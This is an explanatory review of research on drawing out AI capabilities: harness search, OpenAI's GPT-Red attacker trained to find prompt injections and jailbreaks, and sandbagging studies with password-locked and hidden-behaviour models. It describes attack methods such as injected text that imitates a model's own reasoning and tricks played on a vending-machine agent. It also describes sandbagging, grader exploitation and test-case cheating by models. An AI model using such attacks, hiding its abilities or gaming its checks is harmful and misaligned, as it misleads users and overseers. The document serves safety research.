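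Without ALFWorld and LiveMath, the agents' average lead over the best published method falls from 0.15 to about 0.10, and most of the remaining lead comes from spreadsheets.

Evaluators can detect complete replacement by rerunning the finished agent with random outputs in place of the target's. If the score doesn't drop, the harness is solving the tasks without the target. This check doesn't involve language, so it would work just as well on an unfamiliar system. Partial replacement is harder to judge, because the score would fall somewhat and the evaluator would have to decide how much of the remaining score to credit to the target.

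### More reliable success or more tasks solved

Even when the model still does the work, a higher score can mean two things. The agent may succeed more often at tasks that it could already solve occasionally, or it may solve tasks that it never solved before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call more frequent success "elicitation" and newly solved tasks "expansion". (Their "elicitation" is narrower than the usual meaning, which covers both as long as the ability belongs to the model.)

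They used Meta-Harness to improve several agents, then ran the old and new harnesses 64 or 128 times on every test task. If a task has c successes in n runs, its contribution to pass@k is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures. With 2 successes in 64 runs, for example, the estimated chance of at least one success in 8 attempts is about 24%. Averaging this estimate over all tasks gives pass@k.

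Kim and colleagues used LawBench, a test of predicting criminal charges, to compare a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-OSS-120B, which is about six times larger.

| System | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, old harness | 18.9 | 53 |
| Small model, new harness | 44.0 | 56 |
| Large model, old harness | 28.0 | 60 |

With one attempt per case, the new harness puts the small model 16 points ahead of the large one. The lead disappears by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts the small model is four points behind. The new harness mainly helped the small model succeed more often on cases it could already solve occasionally. Of the 25 points it gained on single attempts, 21 came from cases it solved at least once with each harness.

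With the old harness, the small model solved 53 of the 100 test cases at least once. With the new one, it missed 4 of those but solved 7 others. An evaluator who kept both harnesses would have credited the small model with 60 cases, as many as the large model solved, though with twice as many attempts. Keeping only the harness with the best average would have left out 4 cases that the small model could sometimes solve.

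Repeating the test with the old harness had therefore already revealed most of what the new harness could do. Repetition requires no knowledge of the target, so it suits an unfamiliar system, provided that someone can recognise a success.

Results on hard tasks were similar. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. Qwen3-8B with the old harness solved 70.7% of the hard questions at least once in 128 attempts. With harnesses from two searches, it solved 70.7% and 73.2%, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% with the old harness. Kim and colleagues examined 40 harnesses from one search, and none matched the larger model on the hard questions at any number of attempts. When they repeated the search with more hard questions, single-attempt accuracy nearly matched the larger model's, but the share solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%. The percentages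 are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions, so the remaining gap may be two questions.

A new harness let the model do new tasks when the old harness had kept it from information it needed. One HotpotQA question depended on an article about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old harness searched twice, but its second search repeated the question, and it never found the article in 128 runs. The new harness used its second search to look up the name the first search had found. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122.

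An evaluator with the old harness could have run the test thousands of times and still concluded that Qwen3-8B couldn't answer the question. The fault was in the software, since the model could use the article once the harness provided it. A harness adapted from language models to a new kind of system could easily contain similar faults, and a search that reads traces is a good way to find them.

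Changing a single setting sometimes improved results as much as a whole search did. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% within 128 attempts with the old harness, and 88.9% and 92.1% with the new ones. It also reached 92.1% with the old harness when Kim and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from medium to high. People knew about that setting because they had built it for this kind of model.

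Harnesses have had mixed results when transferred to new tasks. Lee and colleagues' classification harness had the best average on nine new datasets, at 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for a leading human-designed harness. Kim and colleagues moved their own optimized harness to three new datasets, where its solve rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the simple harness's. One cause they found in the code was a rule allowing several labels per answer, which came from optimizing on LawBench, where a case can involve several charges. The harness applied the same rule to bank customers' requests, which each have exactly one right label. When a customer wrote "I need a new card and I live in the United States", it gave two labels and got no credit.

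### Conclusions from too little evidence

These searches could test each idea on dozens of tasks within hours. Experiments on a new system may be slower and more expensive, so an optimizer would have to draw conclusions from very few results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing a larger experiment in which agents would spend six days on a research question (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026).

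After two pilot runs went badly, the researchers studied the logs and then asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness. They gave it the results, the full logs and the software's documentation. Fable 5 put too much weight on a single run. It made broad changes to the harness and replaced some rules with others, but none of the changes seemed to fix the main problems.

This was one attempt with one model, and Anthropic had limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, which may have affected the result. The Meta-Harness agent also had mistaken theories at first on TerminalBench-2, but it corrected them after the next round of tests. Fable 5 had no such tests, because each run took days and could use thousands of dollars of computing. An optimizer would have the same problem with an unfamiliar system that is slow or expensive to run.

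### Whether an AI could work out the know-how for a new system

With an unfamiliar system, the AI would have to find out by experiment what counts as a request, which settings matter and which results to trust, as well as improving a harness. Studies of how well AI does AI research give indirect evidence of whether it could do this.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's research its agents can do. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

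The rates vary widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Someone would have to write software of that kind before anyone could test a new architecture at all. (OpenAI's version has to serve an enormous number of users, so a simple test setup might be much easier.)

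Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured progress for METR, which is outside the AI companies. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. METR has since added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A program can also check the results of elicitation experiments with a clear score, so models will probably keep getting better at them.

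METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. This result is the most relevant to unfamiliar systems, because an evaluator would need to invent evaluations for such a system before an optimizer could search for better scores on them.

AI is already speeding up research on familiar systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. Human researchers remain in control. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in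 October 2026* (2026).

One of the two questions in Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment involved TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data rather than language. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to design a method for detecting when new data differ from what such a model was given before. People who had spent months on the same question then graded the paper it wrote.

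The agent handled the engineering without help. It rented computers, fixed them when they crashed, and ran its experiments on the model. But it tried six approaches on artificial data, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no signal inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who gave the paper the lowest possible score, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake in elicitation would be to try six ways of drawing out an ability and then report that the system lacks it. The agent also left 59% of its budget for model use unspent. Tsui and colleagues' optimizers sometimes stopped early too. When they had 25 dollars to spend, a quarter of them left more than a fifth unused.

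The graders knew that an AI had written the paper, and they had their own answer to the question. Some of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on the TabPFN question, though it found and used real data. Newer models may do better, so at the current pace of progress, a result from the summer of 2026 may not hold for long.

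An AI could probably learn to operate a new kind of system by trial and error if it had fast tests and a trustworthy score, but deciding whether a score is trustworthy is harder. Kim and colleagues first scored HotpotQA by requiring answers to match the reference exactly, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" got no credit where the reference answer was "Marcy Playground". Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-8B under this rule. The researchers expected the larger model to be better, so they examined the scoring and changed it. With the first system of a new kind, nobody would know which of two versions should score higher, so a faulty score could guide the whole search unnoticed.

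## GPT-Red: an attacker trained by reinforcement learning

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a language model trained specifically to attack other language models. GEPA and Meta-Harness, by contrast, rely on general-purpose language models that were not trained to run searches. GPT-Red shows how far an AI can improve at probing a target through practice.

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. GPT-Red mostly looks for prompt injections, which are inputs that get a model to follow instructions it should ignore. For example, while a model is summarising a customer's emails, one of them might contain an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. GPT-Red was also trained to produce jailbreaks, which get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse.

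### How the training works

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called self-play, in which an attacker and its targets, called defenders, learn by competing with each other. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so it began with a lot of information about language models.

The researchers made practice tasks from ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web or fixing code, by letting the attacker change something the defender would read. Each round has seven steps.

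1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. It shows the attacker part of the situation, usually the user's latest message and the email, file or search result that the attacker may change.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and submits one.
4. Automatic checks look for broken rules, such as a change to the wrong part of a file. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
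5. The defender encounters the attack partway through its task and carries on.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models' weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

When the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. The defender is also rewarded for finishing the task, because otherwise it could stay safe by refusing to do anything.

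In step 3, the attacker has a command line and a tool that runs the defender on a draft. The tool returns a record of what the defender did, comments from language models acting as judges, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. This feedback is much more informative than a bare success or failure, like the traces GEPA gives its rewriting model. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising an attack after each result worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

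GPT-Red learned to use the tool much as an experimenter would. To find a secret PIN, it repeatedly divided the possible numbers into groups and worked out which group contained it. In another task, an attacker wrote a program that ran five versions of a message five times each and counted the results. These methods would be useful on almost any target that can answer many queries.

The attackers also learned to exploit the scoring. One defender had instructions not to use Unicode symbols, and an attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Such a success reveals a flaw in the grader rather than a weakness in the defender. For jailbreaks, the researchers rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. An evaluator looking for abilities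 needs a similar rule to exclude installed abilities.

Training GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published training run of its kind for safety. Few outside evaluators could repeat the run, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating that defender but worse against others. They therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. A strategy that beats one defender may fail against the next, so training rewards the attacker for finding each defender's vulnerabilities.

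To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks written for each defender on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer well. This is the paper's best evidence that the attacker adapts to its target, which the proposed remedy requires.

Other teams' attackers have also lacked variety. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to attack GPT-4.1 and other models. The attackers became effective but came to rely on a few ways of framing a request. The team tried two techniques meant to keep a model's choice of tokens varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or training against a more varied pool of defenders.

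*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured this loss of variety by converting each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculating the average distance between attacks on the same goal. In three training runs, that distance fell to between 60% and 64% of its starting value, while the attacks kept working. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender during training delayed the loss, but by the 24th round the attacks were about as similar to each other as they were without the updates. A defender that learns is therefore not enough to keep attacks varied. GPT-Red's larger population of defenders may be enough, but OpenAI's researchers judged the variety of its attacks by reading them and didn't publish a comparable measurement.

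Losing variety in attacks matters more to someone looking for unknown abilities than to someone who needs one working attack. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* points to a similar pattern in reasoning models, where those trained by reinforcement learning do better with few attempts but the same models without it solve more tasks when given many. A trained attacker might likewise find common weaknesses quickly and never try the odd input that reveals something new. Evaluators could reduce this risk by also running the version from before this training.

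### How GPT-Red compares with people

OpenAI used scenarios from a public competition to compare GPT-Red with people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. For each scenario, the organisers had specified the user's task, where the attack would go, the harmful action and the conditions for success.

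OpenAI built its own copy of the competition and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-5.5 without the attack training roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from being able to run experiments, and the rest comes from training.

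The 13% probably understates what people could do. The organisers added GPT-5.1 late, and it received fewer attempts than any other model. Participants also didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't concentrate on GPT-5.1 or use what they knew about it.

OpenAI describes one attack found by an early version of GPT-Red as a new class of attack. The inserted text imitates the defender's own reasoning, and the defender treats it as something it has already worked out. GPT-Red's developers didn't know of the idea when their attacker found it, but the attacker had rediscovered the most successful strategy in the human competition, where it appeared in nearly 14,000 submissions. This is still better evidence for search than the "step by step" prompts, because the attacker seems to have found the idea through training, without anyone suggesting it.

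Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't try. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that human testers still find things GPT-Red misses, and that it is weak at attacks that take a long conversation and at hiding instructions in images. Its training included less of both kinds of attack, which is consistent with these weaknesses. Its skill seems to extend moderately beyond what it practised.

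In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real agent: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new product worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. In a separate test, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without attack training each made three attempts at a set of ten data-theft tasks. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

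OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4%. This is weak evidence about how well GPT-5.6 resists other attackers, because it was trained against this one. When the researchers kept whole scenarios and classes of attack out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. To find a system's limits, an evaluator needs an attacker that the system hasn't been trained against.

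### Goals that were not in the training

A new kind of system will probably have abilities that nobody included in an attacker's training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, Qwen3-8B, on 15 goals, mostly offensive language such as insults and threats. They then tested it on six new goals, including getting a model to write malware or to recommend software packages that don't exist.

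A larger language model read a short description of each goal, then wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a marking guide. During training, the attacker received 1 point for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for an output that didn't follow the required format.

On the training goals, the success rate rose from 34% to 85%. On the new goals, it rose only from 21% to 29% for the attacker that had done best in validation, although a version trained against a different target reached 38%. The two sets of goals were scored differently, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Still, most of what the attacker learned seems to have been specific to the training goals. For some new goals, its success rate peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests that further training made it worse at them.

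On a few new goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero. The larger model's instructions had strayed so far from the original description that the attackers pursued one goal while the scoring program checked for another. The scores alone would have made the target look safe. Padmakumar and colleagues found the mistake because they could read the instructions and compare them with what the program checked.

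### Why a broken safeguard differs from an unknown ability

GPT-Red looks for ways to make a model do something that its developers know it can do but have forbidden. The vending-machine agent sets prices as part of its job, so it could clearly set one at 50 cents. The search only had to find a message that made it do so for the wrong person. Someone looking for an unknown ability, by contrast, doesn't know what the system might do or whether any input would make it do so.

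For a broken safeguard, people choose a goal g and the optimizer looks for the input x with the highest score, $\max_x s_g(x)$. For an unknown ability, it has to search over goals as well:

$$\max_{g \in G}\; \max_{x \in X}\; s_g(x)$$

OpenAI's researchers supplied the set of goals G and a way to score each one. An evaluator of an unfamiliar system would first have to invent both.

A success also proves something different in each case. A single instance of private data reaching an outside address is enough to show that the safeguard has failed. A result demonstrates an ability only if the result is good. In an early experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, a program counted a malware attack as successful if the response contained code, so a model could pass with a harmless or broken script. That would be some evidence that the model doesn't refuse such requests, but almost no evidence of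 whether it can write working malware.

Reinforcement learning also needs occasional successes to learn from, and these are much easier to get when the target can already do what the attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a common method, GRPO, in which the attacker makes a group of attempts at the same goal. For attempt i with reward $r_i$, the method calculates

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

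where μ is the group's average reward, σ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds and earns 1 point, its value is about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail and earn nothing, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing. When each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, this happens to about 99% of groups.

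Partial credit can get around this. One of the attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained started with no successes on one set of goals, partly because it refused to write attacks, and ended at 79%. A language model also scored the attacker's prompts and reasoning, so the attacker could improve before its first success. But this scoring requires knowing what a promising attack looks like, and nobody knows that for an ability they haven't yet imagined.

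The two kinds of search overlap. Refusals can hide a model's abilities, so an evaluator may have to break a safeguard before testing the ability behind it. OpenAI's jailbreak tasks partly test ability too, because they score an answer by how close it comes to the most harmful one possible, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can't score well. Investigator agents look for abilities that researchers have hidden in a model, which is closer to looking for an unknown ability.

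### How much would carry over to a new architecture

GPT-Red's main strength is that it learned how to investigate a target, as well as a stock of attacks. Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it to investigate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models without refusals succeeded on only 11% to 55% of goals, while their best trained attacker reached 91%. The training method also doesn't require words, since researchers have used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the Go program KataGo.

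The review *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes a similar division of strengths. It concludes that people work with simple interfaces and targets but can turn a general description of a situation into a strategy, while AI agents can work with any interface or target but need a detailed specification of how to attack. Nobody would yet know how to write that specification for a new architecture.

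GPT-Red has only been trained on language. The defenders that OpenAI names are all its own GPT models. When GPT-Red attacked through pictures, it still relied on words, using an image generator to produce receipts, posters or web pages with written instructions in them.

Attacks carry over between language models from different companies. Dziemian and colleagues found 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest the models share weaknesses because they have all learned to follow instructions. A system that had never learned to do so would not have those weaknesses, and GPT-Red's attacks would probably be meaningless input to it.

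OpenAI could instead train a new attacker against the new system, but much of what made GPT-Red work would be missing. GPT-Red's practice tasks came from a large existing collection, and its many defenders came from years of building similar models. The first system of a new kind would have no similar models to accompany it, so training would begin with one defender. OpenAI's attackers lost their variety when they trained against only one. The developer could perhaps add copies of the new system saved at different stages of its training, though they might be too alike to help.

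## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

When a search finds nothing, an evaluator can't tell whether the system lacks the ability or the search was too weak. Researchers get around this by training a model that can do a task but normally does it badly, then seeing which methods bring the ability out. They know the ability is there, so if a method doesn't find it, the method was too weak.

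Knowing the answer also lets them measure how well a search worked. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, calculate the recovery as

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{search}} - a_{\text{locked}}}{a_{\text{open}} - a_{\text{locked}}}$$

Here a_locked is the model's accuracy with the ability hidden, a_open is its accuracy with the ability unlocked, and a_search is its accuracy under the search method the researchers are testing. If a model scores 20% when locked and 80% when unlocked, a search that raises its score to 65% has a recovery of 0.75. A recovery above 1 means the search also improved the model in some other way, perhaps by teaching it the task.

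### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced what became the usual way to plant an ability. They trained a capable model on two sets of examples. In one set, each prompt x came with a weak model's answer. In the other, the prompt had a password around it and came with a strong model's answer:

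$$D = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion unless the user included a password. It wrote good code with the password and poor code without it. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

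Fine-tuning on good answers worked with surprisingly few examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a page of code. Training on one subject usually unlocked abilities in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

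Training was less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of their best. When there were no examples but answers could be graded, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning failed on models that had learned to output random tokens. GPT-Red's training also depends on occasional successes.

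A smaller experiment is more relevant to systems that don't take words as input. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models had the password lock from the start of training, and others got it afterwards. Demonstrations eventually unlocked both kinds, although models locked from the start needed two to four times as many. The models had never seen human language, so this kind of recovery doesn't depend on language. However, they were transformers, the same basic design as today's language models, and standard training methods worked on them.

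### Stronger locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues strengthened the password lock with circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal signals also change when the password is missing. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that, on code generation, the resulting model resisted prompting but not fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues report that steering largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

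Training doesn't always beat prompting, though. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on models of the same two types. On two password-locked models, a prompt with five solved examples brought accuracy to 58% and 51%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18%. On two circuit-broken models, fine-tuning reached 58% and 29%, compared with 27% and 28% for the five-example prompt. The benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the main comparisons used only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. With so few, ordinary fine-tuning also varied widely between runs.

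Niyigaba and colleagues got steadier results by training only selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text. This method reached 52% on both password-locked models, and 57% and 39% on the circuit-broken ones.

Tan and colleagues recovered hidden abilities without training. They compared a model's internal signals when it answered honestly with its signals when it answered badly, and found the direction in which the two differed. They then reset the signal along that direction to its honest value at a single layer. This worked in 28 of 33 runs on models without circuit breaking, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models. For those, they restored the full ability by inserting the internal signals that the password leaves behind.

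Both edits require examples of the model in its honest state, which an evaluator of a real system may not have. They also rely on parts of the transformer that a new architecture might lack.

### A contest between two teams

In the experiments so far, researchers tested methods on models they knew to be locked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a more realistic test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were underperforming and on which tests. The blue team could compare each model with a small one that it knew to be harmless.

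| Model | Hidden ability? | What the red team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | Trained it to imitate a much smaller model on most tests |
| Oak | Yes | Trained it to do badly on hacking puzzles, and to overuse double negatives |
| Baobab | No | Trained it to overuse double negatives and repeat answer options |
| Maple | No | Trained it to switch languages occasionally while reasoning |
| Yew | No | Took a small model and added layers that do nothing |

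Oak's password was the format of the list of tools it received. Indenting the list by two spaces instead of the usual four unlocked its ability. The odd habits were meant to mislead the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours. It could read the models' answers, try prompts and examine internal signals, but it could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was hiding something, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two models that were hiding abilities.

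Prompting contributed most to these mistakes. The blue team tried solved examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising improvements. Many prompts helped the harmless models at least as much as they helped Cedar. Comparing models with the known harmless one also misled the team, because each model responded to different prompts.

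AI agents that read the answers were also too suspicious. One of them accused Baobab of aiming for a score of almost exactly 50% to avoid attention, although Baobab wasn't holding anything back. In an easier trial game, reading the answers had caught a model that made obviously deliberate mistakes. But Cedar made the same sort of mistakes as a model that really was weaker, so its answers looked ordinary.

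In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. For each test, the team took one correct solution written by a Claude model, trained the suspect model on it many times, and kept the version with the highest score. Training on one example per test raised Cedar above its unlocked performance on every test where its ability was hidden. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak's hacking puzzles, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

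Training removed the locks, but it didn't reliably show which models had been locked. The blue team still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because training also improved harmless models such as Baobab, which gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers focus on removing underperformance, whatever its cause, because this is easier than finding out whether a model was hiding something.

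Training probably produced some of the gains by teaching the models new abilities rather than uncovering hidden ones. It raised Oak's score by 35 points, but the correct password raised it by only 13, which means much of the gain from training came from something else. The clearest case is noughts and crosses, where most models rose to nearly 100% after training on one example. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could learn to beat it by copying the moves in the example.

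Training Cedar on a single science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, because Cedar hid its ability on many kinds of task. Oak hid its ability on only one kind, and training it on other tasks didn't help with the puzzles. With a model like Oak, an evaluator would therefore have to suspect a particular ability before training could reveal it.

### An AI investigator

In that contest, people decided what to try. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave that job to an AI in *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, and secretly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This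 gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The behaviors hidden in AuditBench's models are tendencies, which are easier to notice than abilities because many appear in ordinary conversation. AuditBench is still useful here because the investigator has to come up with the hypothesis itself, whereas the blue team is given a list of tests to look at.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned the target, wrote up to about 25,000 tokens of its own and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. Three of these tools changed how the target produced text:

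- Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the target's answer.
- User sampling: the target writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion: the target continues a piece of plain text with no chat format.

Each tool came in two versions. In one, the investigator wrote every input itself. In the other, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the tool ran them all and returned the results.

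| Extra tool | Runs that identified the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Any of the three, with the investigator writing the inputs | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6 |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2 |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0 |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9 |
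| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3 |

One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting with the target. When the target wrote users' messages, it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

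Tools that produced good evidence on their own often didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator made poor use of some tools. It didn't use the simple version of text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With prefilling, it often supplied words the target would probably have written anyway. The versions with a second model worked better because they produced varied inputs automatically.

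Other tools distracted the investigator. When it had summaries of conversations from the other auditing program, it questioned the target roughly one-third as often. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself.

The investigator also failed to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A tool that reads internal signals showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

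A stronger model might avoid many of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow. But an investigator studying an unfamiliar system would have less background knowledge from which to form hypotheses.

Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with a second model succeeded in more than 80% of runs on targets trained on documents, probably because these targets reproduced material from those documents. The hardest group of targets had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. On this group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

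### Prompting and training compared

Finke and colleagues compared several kinds of training with an AI that writes prompts, testing each on the same planted ability. The target could find security flaws in code, but it had learned to require a password before reporting the kinds that a smaller model usually misses. That smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also wrote the prompts and had ten turns to get the target to reveal each flaw. The table gives the percentage of these hard flaws that the target reported, with the original model for comparison.

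| Method | Password-locked model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.7 | 71.2 |
| One solved example in the prompt | 13.7 | 81.0 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 3.3 | 75.2 |
| Ten turns with the prompting agent | 39.2 | 76.5 |
| Training on unrelated chat answers | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Training on unrelated answers in pirate style | 41.8 | 29.4 |
| Two training steps on the smaller model's answers to the same task | 61.4 | 23.5 |

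If the original model's 71.2% is the full ability, the prompting agent's recovery was about 0.55 and the best training method's was 0.86. A more capable agent might have done better. The training result is surprising because the smaller model rarely finds these flaws itself, so most of its answers must have been wrong. Training on them probably broke the target's habit of withholding without teaching it anything about the flaws.

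The last column shows that all three kinds of training badly damaged the original model, which had no hidden abilities. An evaluator who tested a system only after such training could miss an ability it had before. Finke and colleagues also built a model that resists most of these methods, so a developer or a future model trying to hide an ability could make the search much harder.

Training depends less on words than prompting does. A demonstration needs only an input and a good output, such as sensor readings and the right motor commands. Researchers already fine-tune genome models, which process DNA sequences. But training has three requirements of its own.

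First, it needs access to the weights, which outside evaluators often don't have. Second, it needs a demonstration, or at least a way to recognise success. Taylor and colleagues got theirs from a stronger model. For the first system of a new kind there may be no stronger model, and if its ability exceeds what people can do, nobody could write a demonstration either. (Some abilities may also be beyond the reach of training.)

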